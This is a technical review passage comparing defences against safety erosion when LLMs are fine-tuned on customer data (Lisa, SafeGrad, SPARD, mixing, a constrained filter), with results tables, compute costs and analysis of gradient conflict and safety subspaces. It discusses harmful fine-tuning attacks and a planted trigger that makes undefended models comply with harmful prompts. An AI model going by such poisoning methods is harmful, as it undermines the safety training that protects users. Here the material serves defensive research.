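Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, put the limit on the number of damaged examples. For each safety example i they compute

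Δᵢ = ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ₀)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example and θ₀ are the weights at the start of the customer's job. They then require that the share of examples with Δᵢ above τ is no more than α. This is a chance constraint. Here τ limits the damage to one example, and the defaults are τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

A trainer can't follow the gradient of that share. Each example counts as 1 if it is over the threshold and 0 otherwise, and a tiny change in the weights usually changes neither. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never smaller:

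max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0)

If the average of the ramp is at most α, the true share is too. A general version of the method allows other upper bounds, including a smooth exponential that gives the worst examples the most weight, but the experiments use the ramp with β = 10.

With those defaults the ramp simplifies to max(10Δᵢ, 0), so the condition is that the average of max(Δᵢ, 0) stays at or below 0.005. The experiments therefore enforce a very tight limit on an average in which improvement on one prompt can't make up for damage to another. This is arguably better than the chance constraint. In the example above, exactly 5% of the examples are over the threshold, so the chance constraint accepts the model, and would do so even if those examples had worsened by 20. With the original damage, the ramp is already 20 on each of them and averages 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, twenty times the limit of 0.05, so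 the model is rejected. However, the ramp has the same slope for every damaged example, so a badly damaged one gets no more weight in the gradient than a slightly damaged one.

Let c be the average of the ramp minus α, so that the limit holds when c ≤ 0, and let h be the gradient of c. Each step then uses

λ = max(0, (κc − h · g_task) / ‖h‖²)

θ ← θ − η (g_task + λh)

This is the smallest change to the customer's step that keeps c under control. The constant κ sets how quickly the trainer must bring the safety loss back within the limit after it exceeds it. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1/η, so, to first order, every step must end at or inside the limit. The table uses the two-weight example from the discussion of SafeGrad, with g_task = (3, −4), h = (0, 2), η = 0.1 and κ = 10. The customer's step alone would raise c by 0.8.

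| c before the step | λ | c after the step |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

When the safety loss is far below the limit, the trainer uses the customer's gradient unchanged. When the loss is exactly at the limit, the formula reduces to gradient projection. When the loss is above the limit, the trainer adds enough of h to bring it back to the limit in one step, without capping that amount as SPARD does.

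Entesari and Fazlyab also solved the same problem with a Lagrange multiplier, using Qwen-3.5-4B and customer data that was half harmful. The harmful scores were 34.6 with the multiplier and 32.4 with the filter on AG News, 38.0 and 30.3 on GSM8K, and 31.1 and 31.7 on SST-2. Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points between the two methods. Only the GSM8K gap looks meaningful, though the filter's harmful score on that task had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across three random seeds in the main experiments.

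### What small batches do to the guarantee

The filter's guarantee assumes exact values of c and h, but the trainer estimates them from ten safety examples out of 5,000. If 10% of the examples had degraded, twice the permitted share, about 35% of batches would contain none of them (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and on those steps the filter would let the customer's gradient through. A batch of ten also can't measure a 5% share, since one damaged example makes 10%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a small buffer to c, which makes the filter act earlier but doesn't restore the guarantee. Their jobs run for 2,000 steps, so the trainer checks each safety example about four times on average.

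SPARD checks one safety example per step and compares its loss with τ. This is stricter than the average limit in its formula, because low losses on other examples can't offset a high one. But if 5% of the safety examples are over the limit, 19 steps in 20 need no correction, and the cap keeps the correction small in the rest. Multipliers have a similar problem. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier updated from small batches follows a noisy estimate of the violation and tends to fluctuate instead of settling.

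Neither algorithm checks the model on the whole safety set at the end of training. A provider could add this check with little extra compute, because it needs no gradients, and could resume training if the model failed. Passing would still be weak evidence that the model is safe on prompts unlike those in the set. Ramirez and colleagues count this limitation among the main objections to their position, and reply that using a fixed weight has the same problem.

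### Choosing the limit

Chen and colleagues use τ = 0.2 in all their experiments and suggest setting it near the original model's average loss on the safety data. If the loss is an average over tokens, 0.2 means that a typical token of the written refusal gets a probability of about 0.82. The attack success rate began to rise when they set τ above 0.5. (They describe such values as too conservative, but a higher τ is a looser limit.)

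One τ should suit more customers than one λ, because it limits the loss on the safety data rather than setting a balance with a particular task. The results support this only in part. With the same model, limit and type of attack, the attack success rate was 10.0% on mathematics, 14.6% on code, 21.6% on film reviews and 21.8% on science questions. All four are below the original model's 25.8%, but a provider that wanted a particular rate would still have to test for it.

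An absolute limit also treats examples unevenly. A refusal that starts with a loss of 0.6 may exceed the limit before fine-tuning begins, while one that starts at 0.01 can lose much of its probability without exceeding it. Measuring each example against its own starting loss, as Entesari and Fazlyab do, avoids this, but it only preserves the starting model's level of safety. Their safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful score of 78.6 before fine-tuning and between 77.6 and 79.4 after fine-tuning with their filter, so it still answered most harmful prompts.

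Limiting the safety loss doesn't always keep a model from becoming more harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the Qwen-3.5-4B experiment from a safer starting point, a model trained with a defence called Antibody, whose harmful score was 20.4. With the same settings, the score rose to between 34.7 and 37.8 across the three tasks. The ordinary safety-trained model had started at 35.0 and stayed between 34.0 and 36.0. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on written answers doesn't capture all of the extra safety, and that a starting model with a lower loss probably needs a tighter τ.

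In the reported experiments, results hardly depend on τ. On SST-2 the harmful score was between 31.1 and 32.3 for values from 0 to 0.1, and 35.0 at 0.2. But with β = 10, an example that hasn't changed at all contributes 1 − 10τ to the average of the ramp whenever τ is below 0.1. At τ = 0.05 that is 0.5, ten times the permitted 0.05, so the starting weights already break the limit. The trainer can meet it only by making the safe answers more likely than they were at the start. With settings like this, the model trains on safety data from the first step, so the results are weak evidence of how much damage a provider can safely allow.

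## How much safety each scheme keeps in side-by-side tests, and what it costs

Most side-by-side tests of these schemes come from people presenting a new one. Huang and colleagues compared Lisa with mixing and plain alternation. Yi and colleagues compared SafeGrad with mixing and Lisa, Chen and colleagues compared SPARD with mixing, Lisa and SafeGrad, and Entesari and Fazlyab compared their filter with Lisa and SafeGrad. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, re-ran Lisa as a baseline for a method of their own. It is a weighted sum with an unusual safety loss, which measures how far the model's final hidden state on a few harmful prompts has moved from the original model's. (The final hidden state is the vector from which a model computes the probabilities of the next token.)

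In each of these papers, the authors' own method came first or close to first. The set-ups differ a great deal:

| Test | Main models | Customer's job | Harmful ratio (%) | Learning rate | Safety data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, safety-trained by the researchers | 5,000 examples, 20,000 steps | 0 to 30 | 0.00001 | 10,000 examples for Lisa | BeaverTails moderation model |
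| Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 1,000 examples, 1,000 steps | 5 to 25 | 0.00001 | 100 examples | Llama-Guard-3-8B |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10 passes (mathematics), 3 passes (science questions) | about 9 | 0.00005 | 3% of the customer's data | GPT-4o-mini, rating above 2 out of 5 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B and two others, with extra safety training | 1,000 examples, 2,000 steps | 50 | 0.00001 | 5,000 examples | BeaverTails moderation model |
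| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 examples, about 640 steps | 10 | 0.00001 | 8 prompts for their own method | BeaverTails moderation model |

### Harmful scores and accuracy

Each cell below gives the harmful score, then the task accuracy, both in percent. For Chen and colleagues, the first number is the attack success rate, averaged over four attacks, each using a different harmful dataset. The rows for Huang and colleagues and Yi and colleagues average over the harmful ratios they tested.

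| Test | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Mixing | Lisa | SafeGrad | Authors' new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 34.0 / – | 48.3 / 95.3 | 43.3 / 95.3 | 39.6 / 94.8 | – | Lisa |
| Yi and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B, SST-2 | – | 49.4 / 94.3 | 22.8 / 94.2 | 32.8 / 94.1 | 4.0 / 93.7 | SafeGrad |
| Yi and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | – | 33.2 / 60.0 | 20.9 / 56.2 | 8.2 / 61.8 | 3.8 / 66.2 | SafeGrad |
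| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 19.0 / 77.7 | 87.9 / 86.8 | 73.6 / 86.3 | 19.1 / 78.5 | 30.2 / 85.7 | 9.5 / 85.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 30.6 / 62.3 | 91.4 / 72.3 | 82.0 / 72.2 | 24.2 / 65.0 | 71.8 / 64.3 | 12.1 / 71.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, OpenBookQA (science questions) | 19.0 / 77.6 | 40.3 / 83.7 | 41.7 / 84.2 | 18.8 / 78.9 | 20.6 / 83.3 | 14.5 / 83.3 |
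| Entesari and Fazlyab, Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 97.3 | – | 48.9 / 96.8 | 44.5 / 96.7 | 34.0 / 95.7 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab, Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | – | 53.2 / 29.0 | 49.5 / 54.2 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | – | 67.8 / 94.6 | – | 52.5 / 94.3 | – | 5.8 / 94.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | – | 71.1 / 82.8 | – | 40.4 / 72.2 | – | 5.6 / 82.6 |

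Plain alternation appears only in the test by Huang and colleagues, where it scored 46.1 with an accuracy of 95.2. That is worse than mixing, so Lisa's lead over mixing in that test comes from its penalty on drift, not from alternating.

Every defence here beat no defence, except mixing on OpenBookQA, which left the attack success rate slightly higher than undefended fine-tuning did. But the ranking of the defences changes from row to row. On Gemma-3-4B, mixing beat Lisa with SST-2 but lost to it with GSM8K. When Yi and colleagues repeated the SST-2 test on other models, Lisa scored 50.2 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 31.6 for mixing and 53.1 for no defence. On Qwen2.5-7B, Lisa scored 21.8 and mixing 30.3. SafeGrad stayed between 2.9 and 5.8 on all three models in that paper, but reached 71.8 on Llama-3.2-3B when Chen and colleagues ran it.

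### How much of the task each model learned

Harmfulness scores alone are misleading, because a model can stay safe by learning nothing. Where a paper gives the starting model's scores, we can calculate how much of the harm added by undefended fine-tuning a defence prevented, and how much of the accuracy gain it kept. On the harm measure, undefended fine-tuning scores 0% and the starting model scores 100%. On the accuracy measure, it is the reverse. A model that ends up safer than it started scores above 100% on harm.

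| GSM8K test | Measure | Mixing | Lisa | SafeGrad | Authors' new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | harm prevented | 21% | 100% | 84% | 114% |
| | accuracy gain kept | 95% | 8% | 88% | 89% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | harm prevented | 15% | 111% | 32% | 130% |
| | accuracy gain kept | 99% | 27% | 20% | 90% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab, Qwen-3.5-4B | harm prevented | – | 37% | 49% | 97% |
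| | accuracy gain kept | – | 26% | 80% | 21% |

Lisa scored very well on safety with Qwen2.5-7B, but the model learned almost none of the mathematics. Mixing let the model learn the customer's task almost fully but prevented little of the harm. On Llama-3.2-3B, SafeGrad lost four-fifths of the accuracy gain, yet the attack success rate on one harmful dataset was still 98.4%, compared with 99.8% for no defence. Projection on its own shouldn't produce both results, so I would suspect the way the baseline was run on that model before drawing a conclusion about the method.

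On GSM8K, the filter that Entesari and Fazlyab propose prevented nearly all the added harm but kept only a fifth of the accuracy gain, while SafeGrad prevented half the harm and kept four-fifths of the gain. Neither model is better on both measures, so both could be on the trade-off frontier. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the best method is the one that learns the most while holding harm at its starting level, and their filter does well by that standard. Safe LoRA and AsFT, which use a fixed safety direction, also held Qwen-3.5-4B near its starting harmful score, but their accuracy of about 14% was below the 17% the model had before fine-tuning on the customer's data. A provider with a firm limit on harm would accept this argument, but one willing to accept some harm for more accuracy would want to see SafeGrad at several settings of λ before choosing.

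The accuracy figures are noisy too. Entesari and Fazlyab tested each model on 200 examples and repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. On GSM8K with Qwen-3.5-4B, their filter's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points, which is larger than its lead over the starting model. For classification tasks, they counted an answer as correct if it contained the right label. Scored this way, the original Qwen-3.5-4B got 100% on AG News, and fine-tuning without a defence lowered that to 89%. An answer that mentions several topics could pass this test, which may explain the perfect score.

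### Why the rankings change

In the test by Huang and colleagues, the starting model already had a harmful score of 34.0, and undefended fine-tuning raised it by about 14 points, to an average of 48.3. Lisa prevented 61% of that increase (a score of 39.6), mixing prevented 35% (43.3), and plain alternation prevented 15% (46.1). The methods differ more by this measure than by raw score, but a harmful score of 39.6 is still a poor result for a provider.

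Entesari and Fazlyab also gave their models extra safety training before the customer's fine-tuning job, using 5,000 BeaverTails answers labelled safe, which need not be refusals. This lowered the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-4B from 43.0 to 35.0 but raised that of Qwen-3.5-9B from 43.4 to 54.6 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3 to 78.6. For the latter two models, a defence that perfectly preserved the starting level of safety would therefore deliver a model less safe than the released chat model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had a similar result with random BeaverTails examples. These rows measure how well a defence preserves the starting level of safety, which may not be the level the provider wants.

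In the test by Yi and colleagues, mixing was slightly safer than SafeGrad when 5% of the customer's file was harmful, scoring 3.1 to SafeGrad's 3.3 (lower is safer). At 25%, mixing scored 37.5 and SafeGrad 4.2. The provider supplied two refusals for every harmful answer at 5%, but only two for every five at 25%. Chen and colleagues mixed in about three safety examples for every ten harmful ones.

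Measured by example count, mixing's λ was also only 0.1 in one paper and 0.03 in the other, a tenth or less of SafeGrad's safety weight. Entesari and Fazlyab did not include mixing.

SafeGrad also did poorly in the test at 50% harmful data. On SST-2 with Qwen-3.5-4B, its harmful score rose from 37.7 when 5% of the data was harmful to 44.5 at 50%, whereas it stayed near 4 at every ratio that Yi and colleagues tried. Over the same increase from 5% to 50%, the score rose from 39.5 to 48.9 for Lisa, from 42.5 to 54.6 for undefended fine-tuning, and from 31.1 to 34.0 for Entesari and Fazlyab's filter, the smallest rise of the four.

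Lisa's weak results in other people's tests may be due as much to short jobs as to the method. By default, Lisa alternates 100 safety steps with 900 customer steps. This cycle repeated 20 times in the SST-2 jobs of Huang and colleagues, but the 2,000-step jobs of Entesari and Fazlyab have room for only two cycles, and the 1,000-step jobs of Yi and colleagues for one. Lu and colleagues trained for about 640 steps (20 passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 32) and say they used Lisa's recommended settings. If those include the 100/900 split, the model trained on safety data only for the first 100 steps, when it still refused reliably and had little to relearn. After that, only the penalty protected it.

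Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, five times the rate in the other tests. AdamW's steps grow in proportion to the learning rate, so with the same μ, the pull from Lisa's distance penalty could be up to five times as strong at the end of a long block. That would explain why the model stayed safe but learned little mathematics. They also fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B without LoRA, so that every weight could move. There the pattern reversed, and Lisa had an attack success rate of 69.0%, compared with 74.0% for no defence, 23.2% for SafeGrad and 17.4% for SPARD. With so many more trainable weights, each one probably needs to move only slightly to change the model's behaviour, so a penalty on distance has little effect.

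Comparing harmfulness scores between papers is rarely useful, and a score means little without the name of the test, because results depend on the prompts and the judge. Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab gave the same model a harmful score of 55.3, using different prompts and a classifier that flags an answer if any one category of harm gets a probability above 0.4. Scores vary with the prompts even when the judge is the same. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning, answered 25.8% of BeaverTails questions harmfully and 36.1% of the same kind of questions rewritten as instructions. On a second dataset, it answered under 8% of prompts harmfully, whether they were phrased as questions or instructions.

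### Comparisons between other people's methods

Researchers have a reason to tune a new method more carefully than its baselines, so I give more weight to comparisons between two methods that other researchers developed. The five papers contain a few such comparisons.

Chen and colleagues, who had no stake in whether SafeGrad beat mixing, found that attack success was 10 to 43 points lower with SafeGrad on all three of their LoRA tests. Lisa was safer than SafeGrad on all three, but Qwen2.5-7B learned much less of the task with Lisa. By contrast, Entesari and Fazlyab, who also had no stake in the comparison between Lisa and SafeGrad, found that SafeGrad had the lower harmful score in eight of their nine combinations of model and task, although the gaps on Qwen-3.5-9B were under a point. In their GSM8K tests, accuracy was 25 points higher with SafeGrad on Qwen-3.5-4B, but 20 points higher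 with Lisa on Qwen-3.5-9B and 7 points higher with Lisa on Llama-3.1-8B.

So SafeGrad's advantage over lightly weighted mixing has some support from people who didn't invent it, but which of SafeGrad and Lisa does better is unsettled. Tiansheng Huang, who led the work on Lisa, also worked on SafeGrad, so a simple mistake in running Lisa is a less likely reason for its poor scores in the SafeGrad paper. The results for SPARD, the filter and the hidden-state method come only from the people who developed them. An evaluation in which people with no method of their own tuned every scheme equally hard would be worth more than all five of these, none of which meets that standard.

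Lu and colleagues planted a trigger in the customer's data, much as Qi and colleagues had done. On ordinary harmful prompts, every model they tested, including the undefended one, scored between 1.6 and 3.2. With the trigger added, the undefended model scored 65.7, Lisa 31.4 and their own method 4.7.

In the other test, Huang and colleagues removed the examples that the BeaverTails moderation model flagged and then fine-tuned with no other defence. Averaged over files that were 10% to 100% harmful, the harmful score was 39.1, about the same as the 39.9 for Lisa without a filter. Using both lowered it to 34.2, about the level of the safety-trained model. The test favoured the filter, because the same moderation model later judged the answers.

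### Time and memory

Researchers have measured running costs in three different ways. The table gives each as a multiple of the cost of undefended fine-tuning.

| Scheme | Huang and colleagues: time for 1,000 steps | Chen and colleagues: time for the whole job | Yi and colleagues: GPU memory multiplied by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 (116 seconds) | 1 (253 minutes) | 1 (7.32 GB-hours) |
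| Mixing | 1.06 | 1.03 | – |
| Plain alternation | 1.03 | – | – |
| Lisa | 1.08 | 1.10 | 2.50 |
| SafeGrad | – | 1.54 | 1.97 with cross-entropy, 3.79 with the KL loss |
| SPARD | – | 1.08 | – |

Lisa adds little overhead in two columns and much more in the third. Part of the gap comes from the different units. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Lisa also used more memory, 51.1 GB compared with 48.0 GB, and multiplying time by memory gives a figure of 1.15. A gap of more than a factor of two remains unexplained.

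The most likely cause is how the researchers counted steps. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 steps in total, of which only 900 used the customer's data. A safety step takes about as long as a customer step, so the overhead they measured comes mostly from the penalty. If Yi and colleagues kept all the customer steps and added an equal number of safety steps, the time would double, and the extra memory would bring the total to about 2.3. That is close to the 2.5 they report, though with the default split the added steps would increase the time by only 11%. They may also have used longer safety examples. Film reviews are short and refusals can run to a paragraph, so a batch of refusals may take more time and memory. A trainer that copied the whole model at each switch, instead of just the LoRA adapter, would also need much more memory.

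Huang and colleagues attribute their method's 3.1 GB of extra memory to storing the weights from the last switch, but their figures don't really support this. Plain alternation stores no such copy and already used 2.9 GB more than undefended fine-tuning, so the copy accounts for about 0.3 GB at most.

For the other schemes, the added training time depends mostly on how much safety text the trainer processes. Chen and colleagues mixed in 3% more examples, and training took 2.9% longer. SafeGrad computes a second gradient at every step, which fits the doubling in training time that Yi and colleagues measured with cross-entropy. Entesari and Fazlyab's filter also needs one extra gradient per step and roughly doubles the step time. Chen and colleagues measured a smaller overhead of 54% for SafeGrad, possibly because refusals are shorter than worked mathematics solutions, so the safety batch takes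 less time to process than the task batch.

SPARD's one-example safety checks take little compute, and its 8% overhead includes 3.4 minutes spent choosing the safety data. Lu and colleagues report an overhead of 7% with eight prompts and 18% to 39% with sixteen or more.

SafeGrad needs a lot of compute because of its KL loss, which requires running the frozen original model as well as the model in training on every safety batch. Yi and colleagues keep a separate copy of the original model for this. In their timing test, which used SST-2 with a fifth of the data harmful, the KL version had a harmful score of 4.4 and the cross-entropy version 11.7. Lisa scored 43.3 and used an amount of compute between the two. Yi and colleagues recommend the cross-entropy version when computing resources are short.

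Much of this overhead looks avoidable. In a LoRA job, the trainer can get the original model's predictions by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory. The provider could also compute those predictions once and store them, because the original model and the safety examples don't change during training. Storing them for 100 answers of 60 tokens each, with a vocabulary of about 260,000 tokens, would take roughly 3 GB at two bytes per number.

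If one job in five needed a second run, as in the earlier example, mixing would take about as much compute as 1.25 plain runs on average, including the retraining. SafeGrad, at 1.54, would be worth the extra compute only if it passed on the first attempt more often, or preserved more of the customer's task performance when it did. By Yi and colleagues' measurements, one SafeGrad job with cross-entropy takes about as much compute as two mixed jobs, and one with the KL loss takes nearly as much as four.

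## Does ordinary customer data push against safety?

Gradient projection changes a customer's training step only when the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, and it preserves performance on the customer's task only if the part of the gradient it removes is small. If either condition fails, the extra compute that SafeGrad needs brings little benefit. Both conditions plausibly hold for openly harmful data, but researchers disagree about whether they hold for an honest customer's data.

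### What a cosine near zero means

Researchers measure conflict with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

cos(g_task, g_safe) = (g_task · g_safe) / (‖g_task‖ ‖g_safe‖)

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Cosine values near zero are normal because gradients have so many entries. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the gradients of examples that do and don't teach a model bad behaviour, using a single layer whose gradient has over 26 million entries. The typical random cosine there would be about 0.0002, so a value of 0.02 would be about a hundred times the size expected by chance.

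That standard is too strict, because real gradients aren't random. Any two batches of chat data teach the model to write fluent answers in the same format, so their gradients can share a component that has nothing to do with safety. For a similar reason, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* subtracts averages from its cosines before comparing them. A fairer baseline for a provider would be the cosine between g_safe and the gradient of unrelated harmless text.

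Small batches also pull the cosine towards zero. If the random part of each gradient is three times as long as the consistent part, the measured cosine is about a tenth of the true one, so a measured value of 0.02 could mean a true cosine of 0.2. Noise also flips the sign from step to step.

The average cosine matters far more for the finished model than how often the cosine is negative. If every step has the same length and the safety direction stays fixed, a steady cosine of −0.02 moves the weights 20 step-lengths against safety in 1,000 steps. If the cosine instead jumps at random between 0.02 and −0.02, the net movement is typically about 0.6 step-lengths, in either direction.

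### Three measurements with harmless data

| | Yi and colleagues | Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-3-4B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Customer data | SST-2 film reviews | mathematics problems, database queries | SST-2 film reviews |
| Safety loss | probably cross-entropy on refusals | cross-entropy on refusals | three-part loss with safety neurons switched off |
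| Weights trained | LoRA, rank 8 | probably full matrices | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Cosine | 0.02 | "mostly" negative, swinging around zero | negative in "a large fraction" of steps |

Yi and colleagues conclude that harmless data doesn't conflict with safety. In their measurements, the cosine falls to −0.05 when a quarter of the data is harmful, then to −0.09 and −0.13 as that share increases, and to −0.16 when all of it is harmful. Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that harmless data usually does conflict with safety, and that this conflict is why it erodes refusals.

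The result from Gao and colleagues is weaker evidence of conflict than it sounds, because a cosine that was pure noise would be negative in half of all steps. The same doubt applies to Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who describe the cosines for mathematics and code as mostly negative but also as oscillating around zero. Their finished models fit oscillation better. Fine-tuning on mathematics with SPF cut Mistral's attack success rate from 23.6% to 1.8%. Since SPF never trains on refusals, the improvement presumably came from customer steps that happened to help safety, and there would be few of those if mathematics opposed safety at nearly every step. If the cosine oscillates around zero, SPF removes the conflict from the harmful steps and keeps the helpful ones, so the safety gains accumulate.

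The simplest explanation for the gap between 0.02 and "mostly negative" is that the customer data differed. Clean film reviews did almost no harm in the test by Huang and colleagues, while database queries did a lot in the tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues. A cosine near zero for the reviews and below zero for the queries would match those results. But the difference in data can't explain Gao and colleagues' result, since they also used film reviews.

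Whether the gradients conflict probably also depends on the stage of training. In the one-weight model from the discussion of alternation, L_safe = w²/2 and L_task = (w − 1)²/2. A safe model starts at w = 0, where the safety gradient is zero and cannot conflict with the task gradient. By w = 0.1 the safety gradient is 0.1 and the task gradient is −0.9, and the two conflict at every step until w reaches 1. The same happens to any model that starts at the minimum of its safety loss and keeps moving in one direction, provided the movement affects that loss. SafeGrad's KL loss starts exactly at its minimum, so even a harmless task can produce gradients that conflict with the safety gradient. A cross-entropy loss on written refusals starts a little above its minimum, so the customer's data can happen to lower it.

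LoRA also adds some randomness to the cosine between the two gradients. An adapter usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so on the first step only B has a gradient, which equals the full matrix's gradient multiplied by the random A. With a rank of 8, the cosine compares the two gradients along eight random directions per matrix. Its sign is right on average but may be wrong in a single run. The figures from Zhang, Ma and colleagues avoid this problem because they cover the top 1,000 directions of each gradient, far more than a small adapter has.

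Even an accurate cosine between the safety and task gradients may not predict the damage. Interpolating between Yi and colleagues' figures gives a cosine of about 0.006 when 5% of the data is harmful, which means no conflict on average. Yet at that ratio, undefended fine-tuning led to a harmful score about ten times SafeGrad's. The cosine does not reflect the length of the gradients, and averaging over batches obscures the few that contain several harmful answers.

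### Which harmless examples do the damage

If conflict causes the damage, harmless examples that conflict more should do more damage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues that supports this. They ranked harmless examples higher the more their gradients aligned with those of harmful answers and the less they aligned with those of refusals. Fine-tuning on the top 100 raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

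Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran a similar comparison and got a different result. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised their models' attack success rate from near zero to as high as 85.7%. The examples with the most conflict, those with the least and a random selection all damaged safety to a comparable degree. They conclude that conflicting outliers are enough to cause the collapse but aren't necessary for it. They trace the collapse to the last layers, which turn the model's recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening halved the attack success rate with no further training, which suggests that the model could still recognize harmful requests.

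That result weakens the case for filtering the customer's examples more than it weakens the case for projection. To filter, a trainer has to choose a subset before training, using the gradients at the starting weights. But as in the one-weight model, examples that don't conflict at the start can begin to conflict once the weights have moved. SafeGrad and SPF check for conflict at every step.

The length of the gradient also predicts damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen without using any safety data. Training on the examples with the longest gradients preserved 62% to 72% of the models' safety, by the paper's measure, and training on those with medium-length gradients preserved 83% to 88%. The examples with the shortest gradients preserved even more but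 lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Conflict between the task and safety gradients could explain this, because a long step does more harm than a short one at the same slightly negative cosine, but we'd also expect this result if any large change to the weights damaged refusals.

Two other papers argue that the damage to safety is not purely random. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights throughout harmless fine-tuning and finds that they drift cumulatively towards directions associated with danger. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) works out that safety should decline smoothly during training if updates overlap with it only by chance, but in the experiments it cites, refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps.

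This evidence suggests that ordinary customer data conflicts weakly with safety, to a degree that depends on the task, and that the effect builds up over a fine-tuning job. Such a conflict could do real damage even if the cosines between the task and safety gradients look like noise at any single step.

### How narrow is the safety direction?

Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured how much of each gradient's squared length lies in its ten largest singular directions. The table gives the share in percent.

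| Gradient | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 45 | 48 | 32 |
| Database queries | 35 | 32 | 40 |

In Llama, the main safety directions from a single refusal overlapped with those from a full batch by more than 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that they span the same space. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) also reports that the gradient of one refusal was highly similar to that of a batch in every model it tested. Because the safety gradients lie in so few directions, SPF seems to do little harm to the task. Llama's accuracy on mathematics was 84.7% after fine-tuning with SPF and 84.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its scores on database queries were 0.980 and 0.983, respectively.

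Some of this narrowness may arise because refusals are short and tend to repeat the same few phrases. Worked solutions to mathematics problems are long and varied, so their gradients would spread out more even if safety had no special place in the model. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues compared refusals with answers to SciQ science questions, which are also short. They computed each example's gradient separately and measured how much the gradients shared the same directions. The top five directions held 66% of the total across the top 64 for refusals and 52% for science answers. Safety was still narrower, but by much less than in the table above. By another measure, they estimated 8 important directions for safety and 11 for science.

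### The evidence against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked instead for a safety subspace in the accumulated change to the weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, or of a version they had trained on safe answers from BeaverTails, and took the largest singular directions of the difference as the candidate subspace. They tested five models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

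Their overlap measure uses the same formula as the one-refusal test by Zhang, Ma and colleagues. Take two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them. Then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share five directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap is 0.5. Chance alone gives about max(k₁, k₂)/d in a space of d dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.002 for subspaces of ten dimensions but 0.24 for subspaces of 1,000, so an overlap means little without this baseline.

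All the pairs of updates compared overlapped more than chance would predict. The strongest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics, except in the models trained on BeaverTails, where it was between safety training and mathematics. If safety had a region to itself, the strongest overlap should have been between alignment and harmful fine-tuning, since both affect refusals.

This measure ignores sign, so a weight change and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1. The result shows that mathematics and safety training use many of the same directions, but not whether they push the weights the same way along them. The safety update is also not purely about safety. It came from training a base model that had never learned to answer questions in a chat format, using answers labelled safe, which need not be refusals. Much of what that training taught was probably how to answer at all,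 which mathematics training also teaches.

The projection experiments are harder to dismiss. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the finished update that lay in the safety subspace. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the top alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, without reducing harmfulness any faster. They conclude that this filtering suppresses learning in general.

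Some of the paper's own figures suggest a partial separation. The table shows the results of keeping only the top half of the alignment directions or only a random half. The paper's text says these directions were removed, but the caption and the trend in the numbers fit keeping them. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Top half kept | Random half kept | Whole update |
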